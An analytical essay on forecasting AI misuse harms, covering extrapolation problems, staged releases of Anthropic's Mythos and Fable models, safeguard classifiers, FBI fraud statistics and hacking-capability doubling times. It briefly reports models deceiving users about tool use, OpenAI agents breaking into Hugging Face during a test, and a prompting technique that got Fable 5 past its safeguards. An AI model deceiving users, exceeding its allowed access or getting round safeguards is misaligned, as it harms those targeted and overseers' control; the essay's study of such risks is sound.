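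Researchers at OpenAI have tested something similar for the behavior of models, though not for crime. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved, for example by deceiving the user about its use of tools, and treated the result as a forecast to check after release. They assumed that users would write to the new model much as they had written to the old one.

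For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared this method with assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as before. Where the true rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the old rate was hard to beat, as with roads, and their method came closer in only three of nine categories. Where the rate changed more, their method came closer in eight of eleven.

The forecasts' largest miss was 21-fold. Most of the big errors apparently came from the difficulty of reproducing the tools and other conditions that the model would have in real use. The assumption about users does not seem to have been the main cause, since the largest miss would have been only about 2.5-fold without the other sources of error. These were mostly ordinary users, and criminals may change their habits faster. Still, the result suggests that the assumption that looks most doubtful in a forecast is not always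 the one that fails.

### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

Philosophers of science have studied this problem for decades, mostly in medicine and social policy. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright 2012) distinguishes the claim that a policy works somewhere, which a good trial can establish, from the claim that it will work for us, which a government needs to know. Its main example is a World Bank-funded nutrition program in rural Tamil Nadu, India, that gave young children extra food and taught mothers how to feed them better. Malnutrition fell considerably, and the bank's evaluators credited at least half of the decline to this and other nutrition programs.

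Bangladesh then adopted a program on the same model. After six years, according to a Save the Children assessment, malnutrition was as common in areas with the program as in areas without it. The mothers had learned some of the lessons, but families often gave a child the program's food in place of the usual meal, which went to someone else. In India, mothers had apparently decided what children ate, but in Bangladesh they often didn't, because men did the shopping and in many homes the mother-in-law ran the kitchen.

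Cartwright also gives a formal version of the problem. For each person or household *u*, the outcome *Y* depends on the policy *X*:

*Y*(*u*) = *a*(*u*) + *b*(*u*)*X*(*u*) + *W*(*u*)

*W* stands for other causes that add to the outcome, and *b* stands for all the conditions the policy needs to have an effect. A randomized trial measures the average of *b* among the people in the trial. The average elsewhere will be the same only if those conditions are equally common there, or by coincidence.

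For fraud, *X* would be access to a better model, and *b* would depend on what was holding swindlers back. Suppose 80% of gangs lacked people who could write convincing messages, and the last model raised their takings by 50%. The other 20% lacked bank accounts for moving the money, so the model didn't help them. If all the gangs were the same size, fraud rose by 40%. A forecaster who measured that rise accurately could still be badly wrong to expect another 40% from the next model, because writing is no longer the problem for most gangs. If it now holds back only 20% of them, the same 50% gain would raise total fraud by just 10%. But if the next model can also open bank accounts, the increase might be far more than 40%.

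The same caution applies to trials of AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to treat a single study's findings as evidence about "a specific configuration", because the systems change quickly and their users vary widely.

### The extrapolator's circle

To apply a result from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one, a researcher needs to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But a researcher who knew that much about the unfamiliar case might not need the familiar one. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book at length. A developer could release a new model and watch whether criminals use it as they used the last one, but the answer would come too late to help with the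 release decision.

Steel thought this problem could be solved, and his main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that some molds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. Researchers could not feed them to people to see which animal was the better model for humans, so they compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage is similar in all of them. In the second stage, mice make the poison harmless very effectively, but rats and humans don't, so the rat is the better model. The researchers only had to compare the stages where a difference was likely and would affect the outcome, so they did not need to know everything about how the poison works in humans.

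Steel called this method comparative process tracing, and a developer could use something like it for fraud. A romance swindler has to find a victim, win their trust, get them to pay and move the money. The new model may differ from the old one mainly in how well it wins trust, which the developer can partly test before release. The developer can rely on the record for the other stages, provided the new model doesn't affect them much.

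Harm from the weapon is harder to forecast, even though the developer can test some of the stages there too. The method needs a known case for comparison. Fraud committed with the previous model provides one that covers every stage, but the weapon has no such case. The nearest comparisons involve trained scientists or people working without AI, who differ in important ways from a novice using the new model.

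Fraud forecasts have a weakness of their own because people may react to a new model in ways that change how often fraud succeeds. Trott doubts that comparative process tracing works as well in the social sciences, where causes are harder to pin down and less stable. Steel himself discussed policies that change the system they act on. In one Malaysian village, an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first almost everyone benefited. But landowners had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, so they rented machines, and poorer villagers lost wages they depended on. Similarly, if a new model made fraud more convincing, banks might start delaying large payments to strangers, and the old success rate for fraud would no longer apply.

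A forecast can also go wrong by combining several good studies that don't quite connect. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a chain of reasoning may lack good support even if each step has it, because each step has to end where the next begins, with the same system, people, conditions and outcome. Suppose one study finds that volunteers trust messages from a new model, and police figures show how much the average victim loses. Multiplying the two would be a mistake if the volunteers were students and the typical victim is a 70-year-old widower. Reynolds also cites a real claim that went beyond its evidence. Sellers of legal research software advertised it as free of hallucinations, meaning made-up facts or sources, because of how they had built it, but a later study found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

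### Which past cases to count

A forecaster who works from the record has to decide which part of it to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event can belong to many classes, and its probability may change with the class chosen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud rose sharply after 4 of the last 20 model releases. That suggests a 20% chance for the next one. Suppose also that 5 of the 20 releases were big improvements, and that fraud rose sharply after 3 of them. The chance would then be 60% for a big improvement and about 7% (1 in 15) for a small one. The new model is much better than the last at programming but only a little better at conversation, so it isn't clear which group it belongs to. A forecaster can count only the releases most like the new one, but will soon have just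 two or three left.

Hájek argues that versions of this problem also arise for the main alternatives to defining probability as a frequency, including the view that a probability is someone's degree of belief, though people often see it as a problem only for the frequency definition. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling the 20% a personal estimate, because they still have to decide which cases should inform it.

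*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* is more optimistic about cases where people make many predictions at once, because statistical methods can then reduce the problem across all the predictions, although they cannot solve it for any one of them. A bank that screens millions of payments may benefit from this, but a developer with one model to release probably won't.

The difficulty may go deeper than the choice of a class. Reynolds applies a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to tests of AI. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but if all emeralds are grue, the next one examined will be blue.

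Suppose that swindlers have so far used models mostly to write messages. This fits both the claim that swindlers use models for writing and the claim that they use models for whatever the models do best. As long as models are best at writing, no amount of fraud data will show which claim is right. The claims lead to different predictions when a developer releases a model that is best at something else, such as running a long operation on its own. To choose between them, a forecaster needs some understanding of why swindlers use models.

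### Better and worse forecasts

On the day a model is released, every estimate of the harm it will do is an extrapolation. A developer who sets aside the risk of a weapon because it is hypothetical, but counts next year's AI-assisted fraud as a fact, is being inconsistent, because that fraud hasn't happened yet either. An estimate shouldn't be ignored just because it is a forecast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes prediction, grounded in technical methods and past experience, in the evidence that sound policy should use.

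Even if every harm is a forecast on release day, some forecasts are better supported than others. Khosrowi describes extrapolations as a very mixed family, differing in what they try to establish, what they must assume, and how well supported those assumptions are. Showing that something will have *some* effect in a new setting is usually easier than showing that the effect will be the same size as before, and working out the size when the settings differ is harder still. A forecaster of fraud can often support the claim that a better model will help some swindlers, because earlier models did, but will have trouble estimating how much it will help. For the weapon, even the claim that a better model will help someone may be in doubt.

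A good forecast depends on its assumptions, so a forecast about fraud won't always be better supported than one about weapons. Suppose a developer releases a cheaper version of an existing model that does no better than the original on any test of biological knowledge or laboratory skill. If the original is still available and its price was not what held people back, the developer has fairly good grounds to expect little added risk from weapons, even with no past attacks to count. Now suppose another model is the first that can carry out a whole romance fraud without a human swindler, from finding the victim to moving the money. Years of complaints would show how much victims lost to human swindlers, but they would be a poor guide to how many frauds the model would attempt.

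## The view that harm can be measured as access widens

A developer who doesn't know how many frauds a new model would attempt can partly find out by widening access in steps. After each step, the developer learns something about the new model that they could not have learned from records of earlier models. On this third view, what matters about a harm is whether people can learn from the early cases in time to prevent most of the later ones.

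Developers can usually measure fraud as access widens, because it consists of many small losses. They might not be able to do this with a pandemic from an engineered virus, because the first incident could cause the whole disaster. But whether a harm can be measured in time does not depend only on whether it is amplified or net new. Suppose a new model makes possible a swindle that nobody could have run in 2021, and each victim loses $200 and complains to the bank within a week. That harm is net new, but the bank and the developer can respond before it grows. Romance fraud is an amplified harm, but it takes longer to detect, because a victim may take months to realize what happened. Even then, the developer cannot stop a swindler who has downloaded the model.

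### Learning from one model to the next

OpenAI calls its version of this idea iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of models and using experience with each to make the next one safer. In a 2025 statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company wrote that it used to expect a single moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world. That expectation led it to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, which is why it thinks experience with today's model can help make the next one safe.

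OpenAI reported a success for this approach in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). A few employees had been using a model built for very long tasks, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behavior in real use. But these failures were the model's own unwanted actions, which employees can run into as easily as anyone. Letting employees use a model reveals much less about what criminals would do with it.

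The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gives a different argument for widening access in steps. The computing hardware needed to reach a given level of capability shrinks quickly after the first model gets there, often from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would still miss some. She therefore doubts that anyone can indefinitely keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

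Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a model and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this limited time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might help power companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for such adaptation as a complement to changing the models themselves. To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay a capability's spread or that researchers forecast the capability earlier, for example with trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

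Toner's argument doesn't depend on counting harm. A buffer is useful even before anyone has misused the model, as long as people can tell what is coming. Her version is therefore more promising for the novice's weapon than one that waits for early cases of misuse, but it relies more on forecasting.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman considered misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity relatively low-stakes, at least when a developer hosts the model on its own computers and can withdraw it. He expected that "probably small-scale misuse will happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse".

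How reassuring this is depends on how common small misuse is and how much of it the developer notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small misuse happens 50 times as often as large misuse, and that the developer notices one small case in ten. The developer then gets five warnings for every large case, and if both occur at random, the chance that a warning comes first is 5 in 6. If small cases are only twice as common as large ones, the chance falls to 1 in 6. Fraud is probably closer to the first situation. The chance is hard to estimate for biological weapons, because it depends on whether people who try and fail leave traces that someone recognizes.

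### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, went through such a series of steps in 2026.

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, for defensive work |
| About a week later | Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model with new safeguards against hacking | The public |
| June 2 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations |
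| June 9 | Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards | The public |
| June 9 | Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards | The organizations that already had Mythos Preview |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn | Nobody |
| July 1 | Fable 5, with stricter safeguards | The public |

Anthropic wrote in the safety report for Mythos Preview that it decided against general release because the model was so much more capable than the previous one. It instead offered the model through a restricted program called *Project Glasswing*, whose page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

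This step showed a lot about what the model could do in skilled hands. According to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. In a separate search of open-source software, the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious.

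The restricted step also showed how slowly software flaws were being fixed, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The delay could add to the harm because an attacker with a similar model could use any flaw that remained unfixed.

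Outsiders could check little of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a sound reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. By convention, researchers wait up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw, and Anthropic called disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models could do. But Fable 5, the biggest step in widening access, came out about nine weeks after the program began. The 90 days had not run out for anything the partners had found, so much of the evidence from the first step was still secret.

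The partners' use of Mythos Preview provided very little evidence about how criminals would use it. Anthropic had chosen organizations that defend software, and they had little reason to attack anyone. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Partners like these would be unlikely to carry out attacks whether the model was harmless or extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, so a lack of attacks by them would hardly be evidence for either. They also had little reason to try to get around safeguards.

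Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a handful of members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the program. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly used it regularly but not for cyberattacks. That is mildly reassuring, but the behavior of a few enthusiasts is weak evidence of what criminals would do. More worryingly, the group reportedly still had access about two weeks later, when Bloomberg published the story. A restricted release is supposed to let the developer know who is using the model, and in this case it apparently did not.

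The public release of Opus 4.7 gave real criminals a chance to test Anthropic's safeguards, which detect and block high-risk requests about hacking. Anthropic planned to use what it learned to prepare for a broad release of more capable models. Criminals may not have tried very hard to get past the safeguards, however, because Opus 4.7 was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, and attackers have less reason to keep trying when a model offers them less. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability during training.

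### What the public release could show

Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to everyone. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In early data, the classifiers passed on requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that its staff could spot attacks spread over many requests.

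These measures put the third view into practice fairly directly. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. It wanted to make these jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test.

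Anthropic's judgment changed quickly. On June 2, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still said that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later, Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from a model too disruptive for the public to a public version in less than three months. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on June 2, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. Still, Anthropic based its decision to expand access from about 200 organizations to the public on tests of the safeguards. It could not have relied on measured misuse, because the earlier stages of access to this class of model had given criminals almost no chance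 to misuse it.

Soon after access widened, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code to show how an attacker could exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tested the finding and concluded that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on harmless programming work. Supporters of the third view hope for this kind of cycle, though in this case it began with researchers, and nobody had reported any harm.

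By September there was some evidence about actual misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and influence campaigns. Only one of them involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one.

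This is what Anthropic would hope to see, but it is not strong evidence. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of that period, and Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable or novel, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of misuse. The safeguards may have worked, criminals may have preferred models with fewer restrictions, or investigators may not have found the misuse yet. Even if the safeguards worked, the result doesn't show what criminals would do with the model without them.

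### How long the feedback takes

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why supporters of this view distinguish between harms that people can learn from in time and harms that they can't.

Suppose a country records 1,000 incidents of some fraud in an average month. If incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, the monthly count follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far counts stray from their average, is the square root of the average, or about 32. If a new model raises fraud by 20%, the next month brings about 200 extra incidents:

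200 ÷ 32 ≈ 6 standard deviations

The chance of a rise that large without any real change is less than one in a billion, so one month would be enough to notice it.

Now suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and that a new model may have doubled this to 2%. Each quiet year is slightly more likely if the rate is still 1%. After *n* quiet years, the evidence favors the lower rate by a factor of

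(0.99 ÷ 0.98)ⁿ

Ten quiet years favor the hypothesis that the model changed nothing by only 1.1 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1, a fairly ordinary standard of evidence, would take about 300 quiet years in a row. Even if the model had changed nothing, people would probably not see such a long run, because at a rate of 1% a year its chance is only about 5%.

The result for fraud is too optimistic. Real crime counts vary much more than a Poisson distribution implies, because the incidents are not independent. One gang may send a million messages in a week, and one police raid may stop hundreds of frauds. If the true standard deviation is 100 instead of 32, a rise of 200 is only two standard deviations. If the forecaster has just one earlier month for comparison, and that month was equally noisy, the same rise is only about 1.4 standard deviations, because the noise in both months affects the difference.

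The counts are also incomplete at first, because some victims report late. If victims report 40% of incidents in the month they happen, 1,200 incidents will first appear as 480, which looks like a large fall from an earlier month's complete count of 1,000. Analysts can instead compare the 480 with the 400 reported by the same stage of the earlier month. This works only if victims still report as quickly as before, and more convincing scams may change how quickly they report. Even a clear rise could have other causes, such as a competitor's model released the same month.

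A staged release also makes harm harder to detect. Suppose the developer starts with 5% of users, and that group includes 5% of swindlers. If the model makes those swindlers 20% more productive, total fraud rises by 1%, or 10 incidents in 1,000, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. A small first step limits the harm, but for the same reason the harm barely shows in national crime figures until access is wide.

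The developer can partly solve this with its own records, because its staff can look at the accounts that have the model and may find a single scammer among thousands of ordinary users. But staff see the messages, not the losses, and a romance scammer's message can look just like one from a shy person who wants help writing to someone they like.

With all these problems, it might take a year or two to learn how a model has affected fraud. That is still more than a hundred times faster than the 300 years for the catastrophe, though the difference is smaller than in the first calculation.

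Counting failed attempts can also shorten the wait for evidence that the risk has changed. If there are 100 failures for every success, and all of them come to light, a doubling of the risk would raise the number of failures from about one a year to two. Around ten years of counts would then typically be enough to favor the correct rate over the other by 20 to 1. But this assumes that failures and successes rise together. If the new model helps people succeed who would otherwise have failed, failures could become rarer while the danger grows.

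### What a developer can take back

Detecting harm early is useful only if someone can act on it. On June 12, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of the bypass that the Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who was messaging the model about once a minute to see when it would stop answering, got his first error at 9:59 p.m. A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model worldwide in under five hours.

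Deciding to do so is harder. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It warned that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. The two sides disagreed about one demonstration that had harmed nobody, and they would probably have disagreed at least as much about a doubtful rise in a fraud statistic. A developer that plans to reverse a release if things go badly would do well to decide what counts as going badly before the release, when it has less to lose.

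Withdrawing a model also doesn't help the people it has already harmed. In the invented example, fraud rose by 200 incidents a month. If the developer takes six months to notice the rise and respond, there will have been 1,200 additional incidents, and most of the victims will not have known that the developer was using the release to learn about harm. Supporters of the third view can answer that withholding the model has drawbacks too, and that a small first step keeps the number of victims low. That answer is reasonable when victims lose a few hundred dollars, but much less reasonable when people die.

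Criminals also keep some of what they gain from a model after they lose access to it, such as the code it wrote and the flaws it found. Distillation is a particular problem, because anyone who trains a competing model on Fable 5's answers still has that model after Anthropic withdraws Fable 5, and the competing model may lack the safeguards.

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot withdraw it. They could host the model first and publish the weights only if little goes wrong, but the hosted stage would test the model with safeguards that people can remove once they download it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* also points out that nobody is in a position to detect misuse when a model runs on local hardware.

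Even a careful developer's control is temporary if others catch up. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. That estimate gives a length to what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly people repair their software. The 75 patches for 530 reported flaws were not encouraging, though Anthropic expected many more. Toner warns that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult.

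A sudden jump in capability is an even harder problem for this approach. OpenAI's case for learning from the current system depends on the next one being only somewhat different. When Anthropic saw how much more Mythos Preview could do than its predecessor, it went back to a small group of users instead of relying on its experience with earlier models. It could do this because it discovered the jump before release. Toner describes a case in which a developer could not delay wider access, because someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide circulation much better at hacking.

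Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent harm. A monthly count of incidents is of little use against an attack that lasts only a few hours. Harm can also occur before the public has access to a model, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

OpenAI had suggested that the number of jailbreaks found in past deployments could help show that its safeguards work. Stein-Perlman, who expected small misuse to come first, thought this might make sense for harms where a few successful misusers would be acceptable but a hundred would not. Where even one team would be too many, he did not see how past deployments could provide much evidence about whether a sophisticated group could eventually get past the new model's safeguards if it kept trying.

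## How old the fraud and cybercrime figures are

Forecasts of fraud start from the harm record, and a crime can take a long time to get into it. After a developer releases a model, some criminals adopt it and use it to commit a crime. The victim then has to notice and file a complaint, and an agency has to compile the complaints and publish the totals. The reporting lag covers only the stages after the crime, so it is shorter than the time from a model's release to the first figure that reflects it.

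Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2025 and a gang begins using it in March. In April the gang, posing as a woman, writes to a widower. He sends his first payment in June, realizes in September that the woman does not exist, and complains to the FBI in October. The FBI publishes its 2025 totals in April 2026. By then the first payment is ten months old and the model is fifteen months old, and the developer may well have replaced it.

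### How quickly criminals adopt a model

Some of the best evidence on AI adoption comes from online forums used by criminals and would-be criminals. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts about cybercrime for terms such as "GPT" and "Claude". They kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and the researchers read about 3,200 of them closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

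Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, forum members were talking more about how to get around its safeguards and resell access to OpenAI's models. But Hughes and colleagues found little evidence that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime by the end of 2025. Novices could already get ready-made attack scripts, and when a chatbot's code failed, they didn't know enough to fix it. Skilled members saved some time, mostly on ordinary programming. AI made more difference in schemes that already depended on automation, such as filling websites with junk articles to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and some romance scams. One member who sold content using a fake face described answering messages in a cloned voice and, if a customer was still suspicious, appearing on a video call as a deepfake.

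Forum members began using Claude for programming on a large scale in January 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT came out. Legitimate software companies began doing so at about the same time.

Three years is probably a poor estimate of how long criminals will take to adopt the next model. They may have spent part of that time waiting for models good enough to be worth using. Someone who already pays for Claude can switch to a new version on the day it comes out, so the delay could be close to zero for people who want to do the same things slightly better. It could still be long for people who need to invent a new kind of crime.

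Criminals who want a model without a developer's safeguards may have to wait for one with open weights. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model for hacking in June 2026 performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had previously been 6 to 10 months. Criminals may then take more time to start using an open-weight model after its release.

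The forum evidence reveals little about closed groups, because anyone can join these forums. According to the FBI, organized gangs in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, forcing trafficked people to do the work. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025, more than to any other kind of fraud. The gangs have no obvious reason to discuss their methods on a public forum.

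The number of threads is also hard to interpret. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues took this as a possible sign of success, since members may have worked out what to do and no longer needed to ask. Fewer threads about a tool could therefore mean that members have given up on it or that they use it every day. The researchers reply that if AI had transformed hacking, they would expect someone to be selling the tools or guides, and they found almost none. This argument is reasonable for amateurs but less convincing for professionals.

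An update to the study added threads up to July 10, 2026, and still found no major disruption of the hacking side of cybercrime. By that date, the public had been able to use Claude Fable 5 for only about two weeks in total. The study is unusually recent for research of this kind, but it provides almost no evidence about models released in the second half of the year.

### From the crime to the complaint

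Some victims notice a crime within hours, while others take months. In a cryptocurrency investment scam, the victim sends money to a fake trading site that shows fake profits. Many victims discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw their money and the scammers demand taxes and fees.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public, but some victims don't know they have anything to report. In a program called Operation Level Up, agents contact people who seem to be in the middle of a scam. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), they reached 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% did not know they were being defrauded. Nearly 3,000 people therefore had no reason to file a complaint before agents contacted them, though the figure doesn't show how long victims take to notice.

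Other crimes come to light much sooner. When a company wires money to a swindler posing as a supplier, the real supplier soon asks where the payment is. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen funds, and in 2025 the banks froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases. They could hardly have frozen that much if the victims had waited months to report the thefts.

A year's complaints therefore mix recent crimes with much older ones. If a new model made every kind of fraud more common at once, the figures for wire fraud would probably rise well before those for romance fraud. Someone looking at the totals during that time could conclude that the model had affected only wire fraud.

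Other victims stay silent out of embarrassment, and faster publication would do nothing about these missing cases.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related crime

The FBI released its figures for 2025 on April 6, 2026, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the next day, according to TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits*. The most recent national figures on AI-related crime were therefore one day old when Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous for general release.

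The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the center's 25 years that it had given AI its own section. The FBI had no category for AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024, so no one can tell from the new figures whether such crime is rising.

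The share of losses that victims linked to AI varied by type of crime:

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |

These shares probably depend as much on what victims noticed as on what criminals did. A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI at all. Victims who recognize a celebrity deepfake will mention it, but well-written emails give a victim no reason to suspect a language model. The FBI says that many victims of investment fraud do not realize how far AI may be involved.

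SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true figure is probably higher, but the definition does not guarantee it. Someone who lost money in a fake fund that promised to trade with AI would presumably mention AI too, even if the swindlers had used no AI.

In August, the Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, and so is the federation's number for cryptocurrency. The federation seems to have multiplied every FBI figure by the same factor to allow for unreported crime. If so, the $6.3 billion contains no new information about AI, because it is based on the same complaints as the FBI's figure, which came out nearly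 five months earlier. The estimate would also be accurate only if victims of AI-enabled fraud report it as often as other victims do.

The FBI has a longer series for some crimes. Complaints about romance and confidence scams hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, then rose by 29% in 2025, but the data don't show how much of that rise was due to AI.

Complaints from 2025 were about nine months old on average at publication, ranging from fifteen months for those made on January 1 to three months for those made on December 31. If AI-related complaints became more common during the year, their average age was a little lower. For example, if two-thirds of them came in the second half, it was about eight months. But the FBI counts complaints in the year it receives them, and the crimes happened earlier, so nine months is a fair estimate and perhaps a low one.

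When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, the complaints in the FBI's figures were about sixteen months old on average, and the most recent was more than ten months old. None of the complaints could have involved a criminal using Fable 5.2. It is also very unlikely that any involved an earlier model of the same class, since Anthropic had not yet announced one when the complaints were made.

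If the FBI keeps to the same timetable, it will publish the next edition, with figures for 2026, in April 2027. Fable 5.2 will have been available for only the last seven weeks of 2026. The first figures for a full year with the model will appear in about April 2028, seventeen months after its release.

### What the delay means in capability

How much sixteen months matters depends on how much models change in that time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* offers a way to estimate this. AISI gave models a set of hacking tasks and worked out how long each would take a human expert, timing real experts on more than a third of the tasks and relying on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

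TechRadar reported that AISI thinks this kind of capability doubles every four months. AISI's own estimate in February 2026 was 4.7 months, down from 8 months in November 2025. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also used results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks.

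If capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth over a given period is

growth = 2^(period ÷ doubling time)

The result depends a great deal on which estimate goes into the formula:

| Doubling time | Where the estimate comes from | Growth in 9 months | Growth in 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | TechRadar's version of AISI's estimate | 4.8 times | 16 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 3.8 times | 10.6 times |
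| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research | 3.0 times | 7.0 times |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 2.2 times | 4.0 times |

By AISI's February estimate, models could handle hacking tasks almost four times as long when the FBI published its figures as in the middle of the year those figures cover. By the release of Fable 5.2, the tasks would be 10 to 11 times as long as in the middle of that year. For example, a limit of 16 minutes would have grown to nearly three hours.

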